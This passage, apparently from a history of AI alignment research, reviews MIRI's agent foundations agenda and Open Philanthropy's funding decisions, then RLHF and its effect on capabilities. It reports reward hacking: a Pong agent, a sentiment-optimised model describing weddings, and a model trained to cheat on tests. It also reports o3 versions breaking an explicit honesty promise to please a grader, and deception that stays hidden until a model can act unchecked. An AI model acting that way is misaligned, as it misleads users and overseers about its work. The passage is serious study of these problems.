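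Soares also explained that MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons realistically about the world will face it, so people who want to understand such a system need a theory of it. MIRI had not picked the topic to prevent any particular accident. This is a reasonable way to choose topics in basic science, but it leaves a funder with little to check. Dewey kept asking which specific failure would follow if programmers did not understand logical uncertainty. Soares tried to answer, but later said that trying had been a mistake because the question assumed a method of choosing research that MIRI did not use.

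### Prices on mathematical statements

The agenda's best-known result, from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), shows what success looked like. The paper begins with two ways of being unsure what a computer will print. Someone may know the program but not its input, which was determined by a coin toss they did not see. Or they may know both but not have worked out the output, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this second kind of uncertainty, which can be removed by thinking, without looking at the coin or anything else. The theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Any statement implies a mathematical truth, so if the digit is odd, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is odd, and a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

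Their alternative treats probabilities as prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives a statement a probability of 50% will buy or sell its shares for 50 cents. A slow process keeps proving theorems, which settles some of the bets, and the reasoner adjusts its prices every day. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only limited losses. "Efficient" means, as usual in computer science, that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

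Suppose nobody can efficiently predict the digits of π, and the reasoner keeps pricing statements like "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for larger and larger n. A trader can keep selling shares at 30 cents and pay out $1 about one time in ten when the digits are computed, for an average profit of 20 cents a share. If the price is 4 cents, the trader can buy instead and make an average of 6 cents a share. Only a price of about 10 cents prevents unlimited profits in the long run, so a logical inductor learns to assign these statements a probability of about 10%.

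Traders also force the reasoner to keep related prices consistent. Suppose one statement says that a program will output 0, another says that it will output 1, and their prices are 70 and 60 cents. A trader who sells one share of each collects $1.30 and pays out at most $1, whatever the program does. If the reasoner made this mistake with program after program, the profits would have no limit. The reasoner therefore learns to keep such prices from adding up to more than $1, even before it has run the programs.

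The reasoner can handle even statements about its own prices. An example is "Today's price for this statement is below 50 cents." Traders should buy if the price is clearly below 50 cents, because the statement is then true, and sell if the price is higher, because it is then false. Over a sequence of such statements, the price approaches 50 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this standard. Their algorithm combines all the efficient traders into one firm, gives each trader a budget, and every day looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true. A shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), emphasized how many desirable properties follow from the single rule about traders. Earlier researchers had mostly listed such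 properties one by one.

However, the guarantees don't set a time by which they must be met. A logical inductor may assign bad probabilities to any finite number of statements, because a trader could make only a finite profit from those mistakes. It also wastes computing power and has no method for choosing which questions to work on. Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

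### The 2016 review

MIRI gave Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months that it considered especially noteworthy. At the funder's request, MIRI favored work by newer staff, because the grant would pay for more people like them. The funder also wanted to avoid older work that MIRI had done with Christiano, who was now one of the funder's technical advisers. Four results concerned logical uncertainty and one concerned reflection.

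Open Philanthropy sent each of the four written results to two of its four technical advisers: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. It also hired eight outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors and one a graduate student. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make AI safer. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

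| Result | Outside reviewers | Reception |
|---|---|---|
| Safe self-reference in a theorem-proving program | 1 | Technically impressive |
| A theory of approximate answers to hard problems (draft) | 2 | Very mixed |
| Probabilities that respect logical relationships | 2 | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
| Learning from feedback that arrives late | 2 | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
| Logical induction (unpublished) | None | Presented in person to Dewey and Christiano |

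The paper on self-reference was the exception. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. But the advisers judged the output as a whole to be about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. They stressed the lack of supervision because they expected a supervised student to do substantially more. A critic of MIRI who agreed with much of the review thought this comparison was unfair because it covered only a selection of papers, not everything the staff had done.

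The advisers generally did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial to reducing the risks from AI. Some thought that solutions would help but would be hard to find. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on an agenda with little potential compared with the alternatives. It called its judgment of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative", and reported that some advisers saw significant value in versions of the research.

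Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000. Its reasons for giving anything were mostly separate from the results. It thought it might be wrong about research that few people could assess, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic. MIRI had also described the alignment problem early and in detail, when hardly anyone else was working on it. Part of the money compensated MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review.

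### A predicted verdict

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not the research was going well, unless they had much more time to talk with its researchers. Soares gave an 8% chance that outside reviewers would think the paper on late feedback was "good" on its own, and a 20% chance for the paper on logical relationships.

If MIRI was right, the reviews carried little information. If a funder thinks a research program is equally likely to be strong or weak, and expects reviewers to be unimpressed by 80% of strong programs and 90% of weak ones, a bad review raises the probability that the program is weak only from 50% to 53%. But a weak group would also have good reason to make the same prediction. Open Philanthropy replied that it saw no compelling alternative beyond what it was already doing, which included long conversations with MIRI and other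 safety researchers.

Soares later agreed that two of the papers were technically unimpressive, and said that one of the proofs had taken less than a week. He thought the achievement was noticing the problem. Garrabrant had seen that a reasoner needs to respect both the logical relationships between statements and the statistical patterns among them, but the obvious method for doing either ruled out the other. Logical induction came partly from separating the two skills and then finding a way to have both. Soares argued that reviewers who saw only the two partial solutions were judging how hard the proofs were, not how hard it was to find the question.

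The critic was unconvinced, arguing that if the purpose was to show technical quality, MIRI should have sent the papers that academics would rate highest. He found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing than one involving Christiano and Dewey, who had both worked with MIRI, and thought that blaming misunderstanding made the institute sound like "a mystical tradition". Soares said there had been an honest miscommunication about how the papers would count. MIRI had also submitted a paper accepted at a major AI conference, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet other criteria.

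Soares's explanation fits what happened with logical induction, the fifth result. The outside reviewers never saw it because MIRI had not written it up and had asked for confidentiality. The review is therefore decent evidence about four minor papers and much weaker evidence about the best work the agenda had produced.

### Dewey's credences

In 2017 Dewey published his own assessment of MIRI's work on highly reliable agent design, which did not cover MIRI's other research. He expected parts of the assessment to turn out mistaken. Because he gave probabilities, it is one of the most precise early ratings of any alignment agenda.

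He put the chance that the work would apply to advanced AI at all at about 25%, meaning that it would yield a description of reasoning and decision-making that people could use productively with such systems. He gave it about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI around the time that advanced AI first became possible, assuming that the agenda reached a high level of maturity and that people did relatively little other alignment research. That estimate fell to about 10%, which he called the figure relevant to decisions, when he allowed for other research, some of which might make agent foundations unnecessary. It fell mainly because he was 75% confident that training AI to reason from human examples and feedback was more promising.

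Dewey was doubtful mainly because he could find no case in which a complete mathematical description of an AI system had helped anyone fix or even explain a problem in a real one. AIXI had existed for years without doing so, although two accomplished researchers had told him it inspired them. Soares answered that AIXI mostly combined ideas the field already had. He thought Shannon's work on information and Turing's on computation were better examples of useful theory.

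Dewey also counted it against the agenda that few AI researchers had become strong advocates. He considered whether MIRI's style and distance from academia had put them off. He had an example from philosophy, where he believed MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance that most professionals had ignored. But he thought the reviewers had described the AI papers accurately and praised one of them, which people put off by style would be less likely to do.

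One commenter questioned the choice of judges, noting that all four technical advisers either came from machine learning or favored an approach to alignment that used it. The commenter named several people outside MIRI's staff who knew the work well. Another replied that Christiano had started out on MIRI's approach and no outsider knew it better. Both points seem right. Most of the people who knew the agenda best had chosen to work on it, and Christiano had left it, so there was no obvious group of informed judges without a stake.

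Dewey concluded that MIRI was about the right size. It could continue and might yet prove him wrong, but he was ambivalent about paying for growth. Another commenter found this strange, arguing that if a topic had a 10% chance of being instrumental in humanity's survival, as many people as possible should work on it. But Dewey's 10% was conditional on the agenda reaching maturity. Suppose that doubling MIRI's budget would have raised the chance of maturity by two percentage points. That would have added 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2 percentage points, to the chance of significant help. This could still have been worth the money given the stakes, but that depends on how much extra funding would have raised the chance of maturity, which Dewey did not say.

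### One enthusiastic reader

Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million for MIRI over three years, or $1.25 million a year, close to the amount it had turned down the year before. The critic had bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next evaluation would be no more favorable. He lost, and Shulman had the money sent to MIRI.

Open Philanthropy attributed the change largely to two things. It had by then made several other grants in AI safety, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. It had also received a very positive review of logical induction from an unnamed machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety. The researcher had a reputation in machine learning as outstanding, and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers shared that view. Nobody with comparable credentials had been as excited about MIRI's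 technical work before.

Open Philanthropy said that it would not generally make such a grant on the strength of one review alone. The opinions of most of its advisers still left it skeptical of the research. But it now saw a stronger case that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable because it was so different from everything else. A funder can hold that view and still expect to be disappointed, and in a field where many projects are unlikely to succeed, it seems a better reason for a grant than average approval. But the episode also shows how much the earlier decision had depended on who read which paper, since one more reader and one better paper led Open Philanthropy to increase its yearly support two and a half times.

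### What "largely failed" meant

A result in agent foundations had helped MIRI get the grant, but the money was for general support, and MIRI was already shifting to other work. In 2017 it began a set of mostly secret projects that required more engineering, and these were its largest focus for the next three years.

In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* announced that this effort had "largely failed". Soares said he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. They had wanted practical foundations for an AI that people could align, without relying on the methods behind modern machine learning, which improve a program through a huge number of small adjustments. Soares did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Part of the problem was that they expected very capable AI to arrive before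 they could finish.

A MIRI staff member explained that the cutback applied to the projects begun in 2017, not to the older work on agent foundations, after some readers took the announcement to mean that MIRI had given up on that work. The same announcement presented new results in agent foundations. One was Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which do not assume a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment. Another was infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of learning when the truth may not be among the possibilities the learner considers, the problem that caused so much trouble for assistance games.

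Both programs assumed that systems built by ordinary machine learning would be very hard to align, and that a small group could find something more principled in time to matter. The failure of the 2017 projects is evidence against the second assumption, but it is little evidence about whether the theorems of agent foundations are important. MIRI kept most of the 2017 research private, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it used those theorems. Progress toward the 2020 goal of a complete theory of an agent within its own world is a better test of the older program, and the announcement reported nothing close to such a theory.

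By the time of its 2024 strategy update, MIRI thought it very unlikely that anyone would solve alignment in time, and it now put policy and public communication ahead of research. It had kept the agent foundations team the same size in 2021 and 2022. In June, MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting ways with the team. Its leaders had considered giving the researchers a new focus or sponsoring them as an independent group, but decided against both. A staff member explained that the leadership as a whole did not have enough hope in the work to keep supporting it, though he thought it did more good than harm.

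Abram Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. The process had taken up much of his research time that year, and he had been unemployed for over a month. One reader asked why an organization that wanted governments to pause AI would drop the kind of research a pause was meant to allow time for. Several former members applied for funding through a new network called AFFINE, but it received relatively little, and most had to seek grants separately.

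Agent foundations research continues on a small scale and with looser boundaries. At the end of 2025, MIRI still supported a little technical alignment research of its own, although its main teams worked on communications and governance. Ngo, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, took up agent foundations around 2024 and was still working on it in 2026. He also includes in the field some research on multi-agent game theory and on using causal diagrams to define what an agent is.

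### Did the funder defer to prestige?

In a 2026 history of the alignment field, Ngo counts Open Philanthropy's treatment of MIRI among the main mistakes. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, had heard MIRI's arguments about AI risk in 2007. He later said the most important fact about the arguments, for him, was that no impressive experts endorsed them. He changed his mind after Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* won over some prominent people. Ngo argues that because relying on prestige had misled Karnofsky for years, he should have given generously to the people who had been right. Karnofsky instead gave most of the money to prestigious institutions.

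The 2016 grant to MIRI was about a tenth of what Russell's center received. In 2017, MIRI received $3.75 million, less than 10% of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety, while university groups received almost $10 million and OpenAI $30 million. Ngo objects especially to Dewey's argument that agent foundations had few supporters among AI researchers. Most of those researchers did not yet take the risk seriously, so Ngo thinks the funder was letting the wrong people judge. He acknowledges a conflict of interest because he now works in the field, but says he was fairly dismissive of it for his first five years in AI safety.

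Wei Dai, whose work on decision theory Ngo had praised, replied that MIRI was bad at strategy too. Around 2013 its plan was for a small team, perhaps with a single philosopher, to build an AI that would improve itself. Dai said that more money in 2016 would have paid for that plan. When Ngo asked for evidence that the plan still existed in 2016, Dai answered that he could not remember or find any clear retraction of it until much later. He also said that a former employee had told him of attempts to recruit people for a serious push toward very capable AI, though he acknowledged that the intended system had become more limited by then. Ngo thought that the plan would at least have failed gracefully, because nobody would have built anything without first solving agent foundations.

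The 2017 projects give Dai's point some support, since MIRI used its larger budget to look for a new way to build AI. They also support Ngo's point, since the effort failed, MIRI said so, and it produced no dangerous system.

Other replies were about the value of the research itself. An early contributor, whose result underlies one of the papers Ngo admires, said the research had little connection to the AI systems people are now building. He called it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, and left it to others to say whether it deserved funding. Someone else argued that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories as neat as those of physics. Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin, when those subjects also looked like a mess. This is a fair reply to anyone who is certain that no such theory exists,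 but it gives no reason to expect one soon or from this group.

Ngo's charge of deference to prestige fits some of the record better than the rest. The 2016 review is a poor example. Dewey spent his 100 hours on understanding the arguments, the advisers included a former collaborator, and the most favorable comments on the agenda's relevance came from people who already cared about the risk. Dewey's reliance on the lack of advocates is a better example, although he discussed the objection and explained why it did not persuade him. The best example may be the 2017 grant, which favored MIRI. Praise from one person persuaded the funder, which listed that person's standing in machine learning among its reasons.

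### What could settle it

Dewey said that if researchers could use a formal theory of reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in an existing AI system, he would think such theories more likely to help with later ones. In the discussion of his assessment, someone suggested AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. AlphaGo estimates the results of calculations too long to carry out, which is a form of logical uncertainty, so a theory of logical uncertainty might show how such programs fail. Researchers could try this without waiting for superintelligence, and a success would have been a much stronger argument for the research than endorsements. In his history, Ngo praises several theoretical results for their depth but cites no such application.

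MIRI's later funding is close to a test of what more money would have done, though nobody can observe that directly. Its budget in 2016 was about $1.75 million. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy alone and spent more than $7.4 million. Its leaders could have put most of this into agent foundations and chose not to. When they ended the team in 2024, they cited lack of hope, not lack of funds. This makes it hard to blame the small 2016 grant for the agenda's decline. Ngo could still answer that early money affects more than one organization, because newcomers use it to judge which questions are worth their careers.

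Ngo says that leading researchers in agent foundations can see a path to a theory as powerful as expected utility theory, which changed how people think about decisions. They may be right, and they may be the only ones who know enough to see it. But researchers who saw no such path would seldom have stayed in the field, so agreement among those who remain is weaker evidence than it looks.

### The four tests

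The results seem to be correct. The reviewers criticized the papers as unimpressive, not as wrong, and the later disputes were about relevance. A revised version of the draft that received mixed reviews eventually appeared in a journal. "Logical Induction" also achieved its aim of showing that one rule about traders can produce many of the properties people had wanted from a reasoner with limited time.

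Open Philanthropy's advisers identified the main obstacle ahead of time. Ten years into their 20-year window, all the most capable AI systems use deep learning, and agent foundations has had little to offer the people who build them. Because their forecast was conditional, the advisers didn't predict deep learning's success, but they correctly judged what it would mean for this agenda. MIRI also forecast its own reviews well. It didn't foresee that time would be an obstacle, and it found progress too slow after setting a goal for 2020.

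Few people outside the field have used the work. A MIRI employee, who was not a neutral judge, wrote in late 2025 that the team had been a "slam dunk" for its time and that its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. If so, the work has influenced how people think about AI rather than how they build it, which is hard to measure.

It is not yet known whether the work makes very capable AI safer. Some supporters hope that AI research assistants will make slow theoretical work much faster, and wanted people to be ready for that. The record so far fits Dewey's 10% well, but it would fit 2% or 30% almost as well, because all three imply that the agenda would probably not be decisive. The size of the grant depended heavily on which estimate was used.

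## Learning from human feedback

Dewey doubted agent foundations largely because he had hopes for an alternative, in which machines would learn from people how to reason. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all used RLHF, a related idea, to build their early chatbots. None of the other five agendas has reached as many users. Alignment researchers are divided over RLHF, and some think it did more to speed up AI than to make it safe.

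### How comparisons become a reward

Many goals are easier to recognize than to write down. Nobody has a formula for a good apology, but most people can say which of two apologies is better. In RLHF, a model produces pairs of outputs, and a person picks the better one in each pair. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by scoring each output. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model, the policy, to produce higher-scoring outputs.

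The reward model turns scores into predictions with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If output A has score a and output B has score b, then

P(a person prefers A) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Suppose the reward model gives one apology a score of 2 and another a score of 1. The predicted chance that a rater will prefer the first is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), or 73%, but the rater prefers the second. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice, which is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. It would have been only 0.31 if the rater had chosen the first. Training reduces the penalty by moving the scores closer together, perhaps to 1.6 and 1.4, which lowers the prediction for the first apology to 55%. After thousands of comparisons, the scores reflect what raters tend to like.

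Only the difference between scores matters, as with the Elo ratings of chess players. The formula also treats people as "noisily rational", as later inverse reinforcement learning algorithms did.

The reward model is reliable only for outputs similar to those that people have compared. A policy that trains against it for too long may find strange outputs that score highly. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells Christiano's story about an OpenAI model that was trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Wedding parties apparently earned the highest scores, and the model ended up describing one whatever the prompt. Developers usually guard against this by penalizing the policy for drifting too far from the model they started with.

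### Backflips in under an hour

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games. Raters watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and usually took three to five seconds to choose. Most were contractors who knew only a sentence or two about the task. They compared new clips as the policy improved, and the researchers kept training the reward model on these new comparisons. Because raters sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious, the researchers assumed that 10% of answers were random. In the example above, this would lower the prediction from 73% to 71%.

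With 700 human comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots that trained on the true reward function. Results on the Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback outperformed the standard algorithm, because raters rewarded any progress toward passing other cars. In Q*bert, the agent never completed the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

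The researchers also taught behavior for which they had no reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. By their estimate, 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing for an Atari game about $25. Christiano (2023) recalled in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that, before this work, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought the approach was impractical because human judgments were expensive. If this later recollection is accurate, the 2017 paper refuted an early assessment within a few months of work.

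The paper also recorded a failure in runs where a program with access to the true score replaced the human raters. When the program gave all its feedback at the start, the reward model sometimes captured only part of the goal. An agent playing Pong then learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same volley could continue forever.

### What Dewey's 75% referred to

Dewey's 75%, from the same year, was for a broader idea he called "learning to reason from humans". The idea was to train a system to reason in ways that match human examples or that people approve of. The system could then reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. He also hoped that such systems could detect unfamiliar situations and consult people before acting.

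Dewey took much of this from Christiano's writing, though he did not claim to represent Christiano's whole approach. One argument he borrowed was that the system does not need a perfect model of people, because even a vague understanding is enough to know that they would not approve of being killed. A system that starts out roughly right will ask questions and avoid manipulating anyone, which should help it improve. His confidence was limited because little work existed, learned rules of reasoning might make a very powerful system harder to align, and parts of agent foundations might be necessary.

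RLHF as companies came to use it is narrower than Dewey's version. Raters mostly compare finished answers, and the reward does not depend on how the model reached them. Suppose a patient asks whether to stop taking a medicine. In Dewey's version, people would train the model to weigh the side effects, identify missing information about the patient, and decide whether to refer the question to a doctor. In ordinary RLHF, a rater sees two replies and picks the one that seems better. A model could earn that reward by reasoning well or by learning to sound careful.

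Dewey compared two research directions, and the one he preferred fits the AI systems that people went on to build. He also said he would be very surprised if it did not apply to early advanced AI, and this part of his forecast looks good. He expected it to be safe because people would approve of the reasoning itself. That remains largely untested because companies mostly reward results, so the popularity of RLHF does not prove him right.

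### Doubts at the time

Several readers of Dewey's assessment questioned the 75%. One suspected that Christiano's approach looked better than MIRI's only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Christiano replied that his proposals were easier to criticize because they were more concrete, and that MIRI would eventually face many of the same problems. Dewey said he found Christiano's arguments easier to follow and more solid. Another reader worried that an approach so close to ordinary machine learning would fail for reasons that many people were all overlooking.

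A more specific objection in the same discussion was that if human overseers forbid an AI to use powerful methods they don't understand, it may lose to a rival whose overseers allow them. One participant expected that safety would continue to reduce performance greatly, so only a developer well ahead of its competitors could accept the loss.

The commenter who had questioned the choice of judges for MIRI pointed out that two of them, Christiano and Amodei, worked at OpenAI, which received a much larger grant from Open Philanthropy. The commenter saw no sign that the funder had asked similarly skeptical experts to examine OpenAI. The grant was not specifically for work on human feedback, but OpenAI did much of that work.

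Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's larger plan, iterated amplification, in which a person answers a hard question with the help of many AI assistants, a new AI learns to imitate the whole team, and the process repeats with the new AI as the assistant. The hope is that if imitating people is safe, each stage will be safe too. According to the summary of Yudkowsky's critique in *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), the plan hides the hard part of the problem in how the assistants interact. Even if each assistant is safe, the team could still make a disastrous decision that no member would have made alone. This is a reason to doubt amplification, but it is not a prediction about RLHF, which doesn't use a team of assistants.

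It is harder to establish when people first worried that human feedback would speed up AI. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in early 2023 that he had been arguing this for two years, telling colleagues that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling language models. He recalled Christiano answering that if the effect were so large, companies interested only in capabilities would already be working on RLHF. Habryka admitted that he might be misremembering.

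### From experiment to product

OpenAI first tried the method on language models in 2017, soon after the Atari experiments, but the attempt was not promising enough to expand. Geoffrey Irving, who wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate, built a larger team that completed its first language project in 2019. Christiano later ran the team, and Leike took over when Christiano left in 2021.

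Their work led to InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that followed instructions. OpenAI reported that its raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to those from a GPT-3 with 175 billion. The comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because InstructGPT had also learned from answers that people wrote for it. The preferences of the same raters had also shaped InstructGPT's training.

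ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and by one estimate had 100 million monthly users within two months. DeepMind used RLHF for a chatbot called Sparrow. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, later said he had expected this to fail because it "seemed too easy".

Human preferences are now one source of feedback among several. Developers typically train a model on examples of good answers first, then apply reinforcement learning with different graders for different tasks. Some graders are reward models trained on human comparisons. Others are language models that score answers against written principles, an approach Anthropic introduced as Constitutional AI. For programming and mathematics, developers can often use automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, avoids some errors of human judgment, but an answer can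 pass the check without doing what the developer wanted.

### Did the research help safety?

In a 2023 essay, Christiano defended his work on RLHF, arguing that researchers can't learn much about a simple method's failures, or persuade others to care about them, until somebody has built it. More ambitious plans such as debate also need a model to learn a reward from expensive human judgments. He did not think RLHF would be enough for very capable AI. People might fail to foresee the consequences of a model's actions, and a model might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to respond. He thought existing arguments made such deception plausible but could not justify putting its probability at 90% rather than 50%.

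He was less worried about speeding up AI. He thought that RLHF was not yet very important to profits, that imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF eventually. He made a "wild" guess that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

Habryka disagreed in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and estimated that ChatGPT's effect on AI was equivalent to about $10 billion of investment. Christiano gave more credit to the chat interface, easy access, and a public that had not noticed how good language models had become. He expected that a ChatGPT trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a similar effect.

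The evidence on this point was inconclusive. OpenAI had released a model trained to imitate highly rated answers, then a successor trained by reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano thought the improvement was real but modest, while another participant noted that the two models might have started from different data. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved so erratically in early 2023 that Habryka called it "economically unviable". He took this as evidence that RLHF was important, because Sydney seemed to have been trained without it, but he was relying on an outsider's guess about its training.

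Habryka and Christiano were closer on the numbers than this suggests. Habryka thought total AI investment that year was $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of it. Christiano said he could probably accept that, and estimated that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the money would speed up AI several times more than ordinary investment, because more of it would go toward building very capable systems. Their estimates covered ChatGPT as a whole, and they never settled how much of its effect to attribute to RLHF.

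In 2026, Ngo argued more broadly that alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had pushed capabilities forward while telling themselves they were working on safety. In his view, a farsighted person who cared only about capabilities would have written nearly the same RLHF papers. Christiano, Irving and Leike had justified the work as a first step toward scalable oversight, methods that help people supervise AI on tasks they can't easily judge alone. Ngo says the next step essentially never came.

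Ngo also attacked the defense that somebody else would have built RLHF. He wrote that this would most likely have been another group of alignment researchers making the same excuse. This is a strong reply to the claim that adoption was inevitable, at least on the timescale that mattered. But he does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world. His main conclusion is that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals should not have great power.

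The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team answered that Ngo had weighed the downsides more carefully than the benefits. He argued that researchers need to understand RLHF before they test something like debate, because otherwise they cannot tell whether debate itself works or all the benefit comes from the human judgments it uses. He thought some acceleration was unavoidable, since many of the faults that make AI a worse product are also alignment faults. Today's AI could be much less safe, for example if it did not reason in text that people can read. He compared himself to engineers who make weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that this also makes an army more effective.

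He granted Ngo one important point. Christiano had argued that avoiding RLHF would let unused potential build up, making progress slower at first and more abrupt later. This assumes that something else, such as the supply of chips, will limit the pace later. The Anthropic researcher thought the argument looked weak now that many people take seriously the possibility of AI rapidly improving its own software.

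Ngo replied that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened without the research, and that much of what had gone well was luck. That uncertainty applies to his own charge too. If other companies would have developed RLHF two years later, the original researchers are responsible for two years of its benefits and harms. One reader of Ngo's essay objected to accounts that credit the researchers with the benefits but treat the harms as inevitable. Habryka and Ngo seem to have the better case on commercial value, because three leading companies chose the method. It is still unclear whether the safety benefits outweighed that effect.

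### Learning to please the grader

A model that follows its developers' intentions and a model that seeks its grader's approval will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles and company memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, while the second copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style its grader supposedly prefers, the model is following the grader over the users.

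They first tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified each time whom the model had been trained to please. They then examined versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to break an explicit promise of honesty to complete its task. The documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader wanted.

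| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so the 87% does not mean that the documents taught it to lie. The 9% is more informative because it shows that the late version could keep its promises, and mostly did when it believed that the grader wanted honesty. The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions also tended to side more with the grader, while their choices between other authorities changed little.

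Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues compared an OpenAI model with a version that had learned to cheat on programming tests. The grader's supposed preferences shifted the original model's behavior by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's by 86 points.

These experiments do not test RLHF directly, and they used versions of o3 from partway through training. But human feedback creates the same ambiguity. If people reward answers that look correct, a model can learn to be correct or only to look correct, and raters who can't tell the difference will reward both. Training against each bad behavior may not help, because a model that aims to please its grader can learn what the grader wants in that situation and keep the same aim.

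### How the forecasts held up

The 2017 results have held up well. People can teach a model a complicated goal with a practical number of comparisons, and later work extended the method from backflips to conversation. RLHF's inventors did not make the broader claim that it would align very capable AI.

The critics' record is more uneven. The participant who expected safety to greatly reduce performance was wrong about RLHF, which made language models more useful and easier to sell. Habryka was worried about exactly that, and his warning looks better, although we have only his memory of when he first held this view. The concern about competing with less restrained AI also fits what happened later, when companies turned to automatic checks that reward results without anyone approving the steps. Yudkowsky's objection is harder to judge because no leading company has relied on iterated amplification.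 The researchers themselves anticipated the problem of flawed rewards, and their Pong agent was an early example.

RLHF has been used more widely than any of the researchers who assessed it early on seem to have expected. But companies would have had commercial reasons to adopt it even if it did nothing to reduce the risks from very capable AI. Users reward assistants that are pleasant, helpful and apparently honest. Their satisfaction is weak evidence of how a model will act when nobody can check its work, or when it no longer needs anyone's approval.

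Some researchers still see the behavior of current models as good news. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes models as becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, who directs a program at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. RLHF may deserve some credit for the behavior that reassured them. The o3 experiments show why that behavior is weak evidence about more capable systems, since a model that optimizes only for its grader's approval could behave the same way. A better test would be to change a model's beliefs about what its human raters want and measure whether its behavior also changes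 on work they cannot check.

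## Debate between AI systems

In ordinary RLHF, a rater who cannot see what is wrong with an answer may reward it anyway. Debate adds a second AI that has an incentive to point out the flaw. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems much more capable than themselves.

### The game

Two copies of a model each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. One copy wins exactly when the other loses, so developers can train the model by having it play against itself, as they do for Go. After training, they can skip the debate and use the opening answer.

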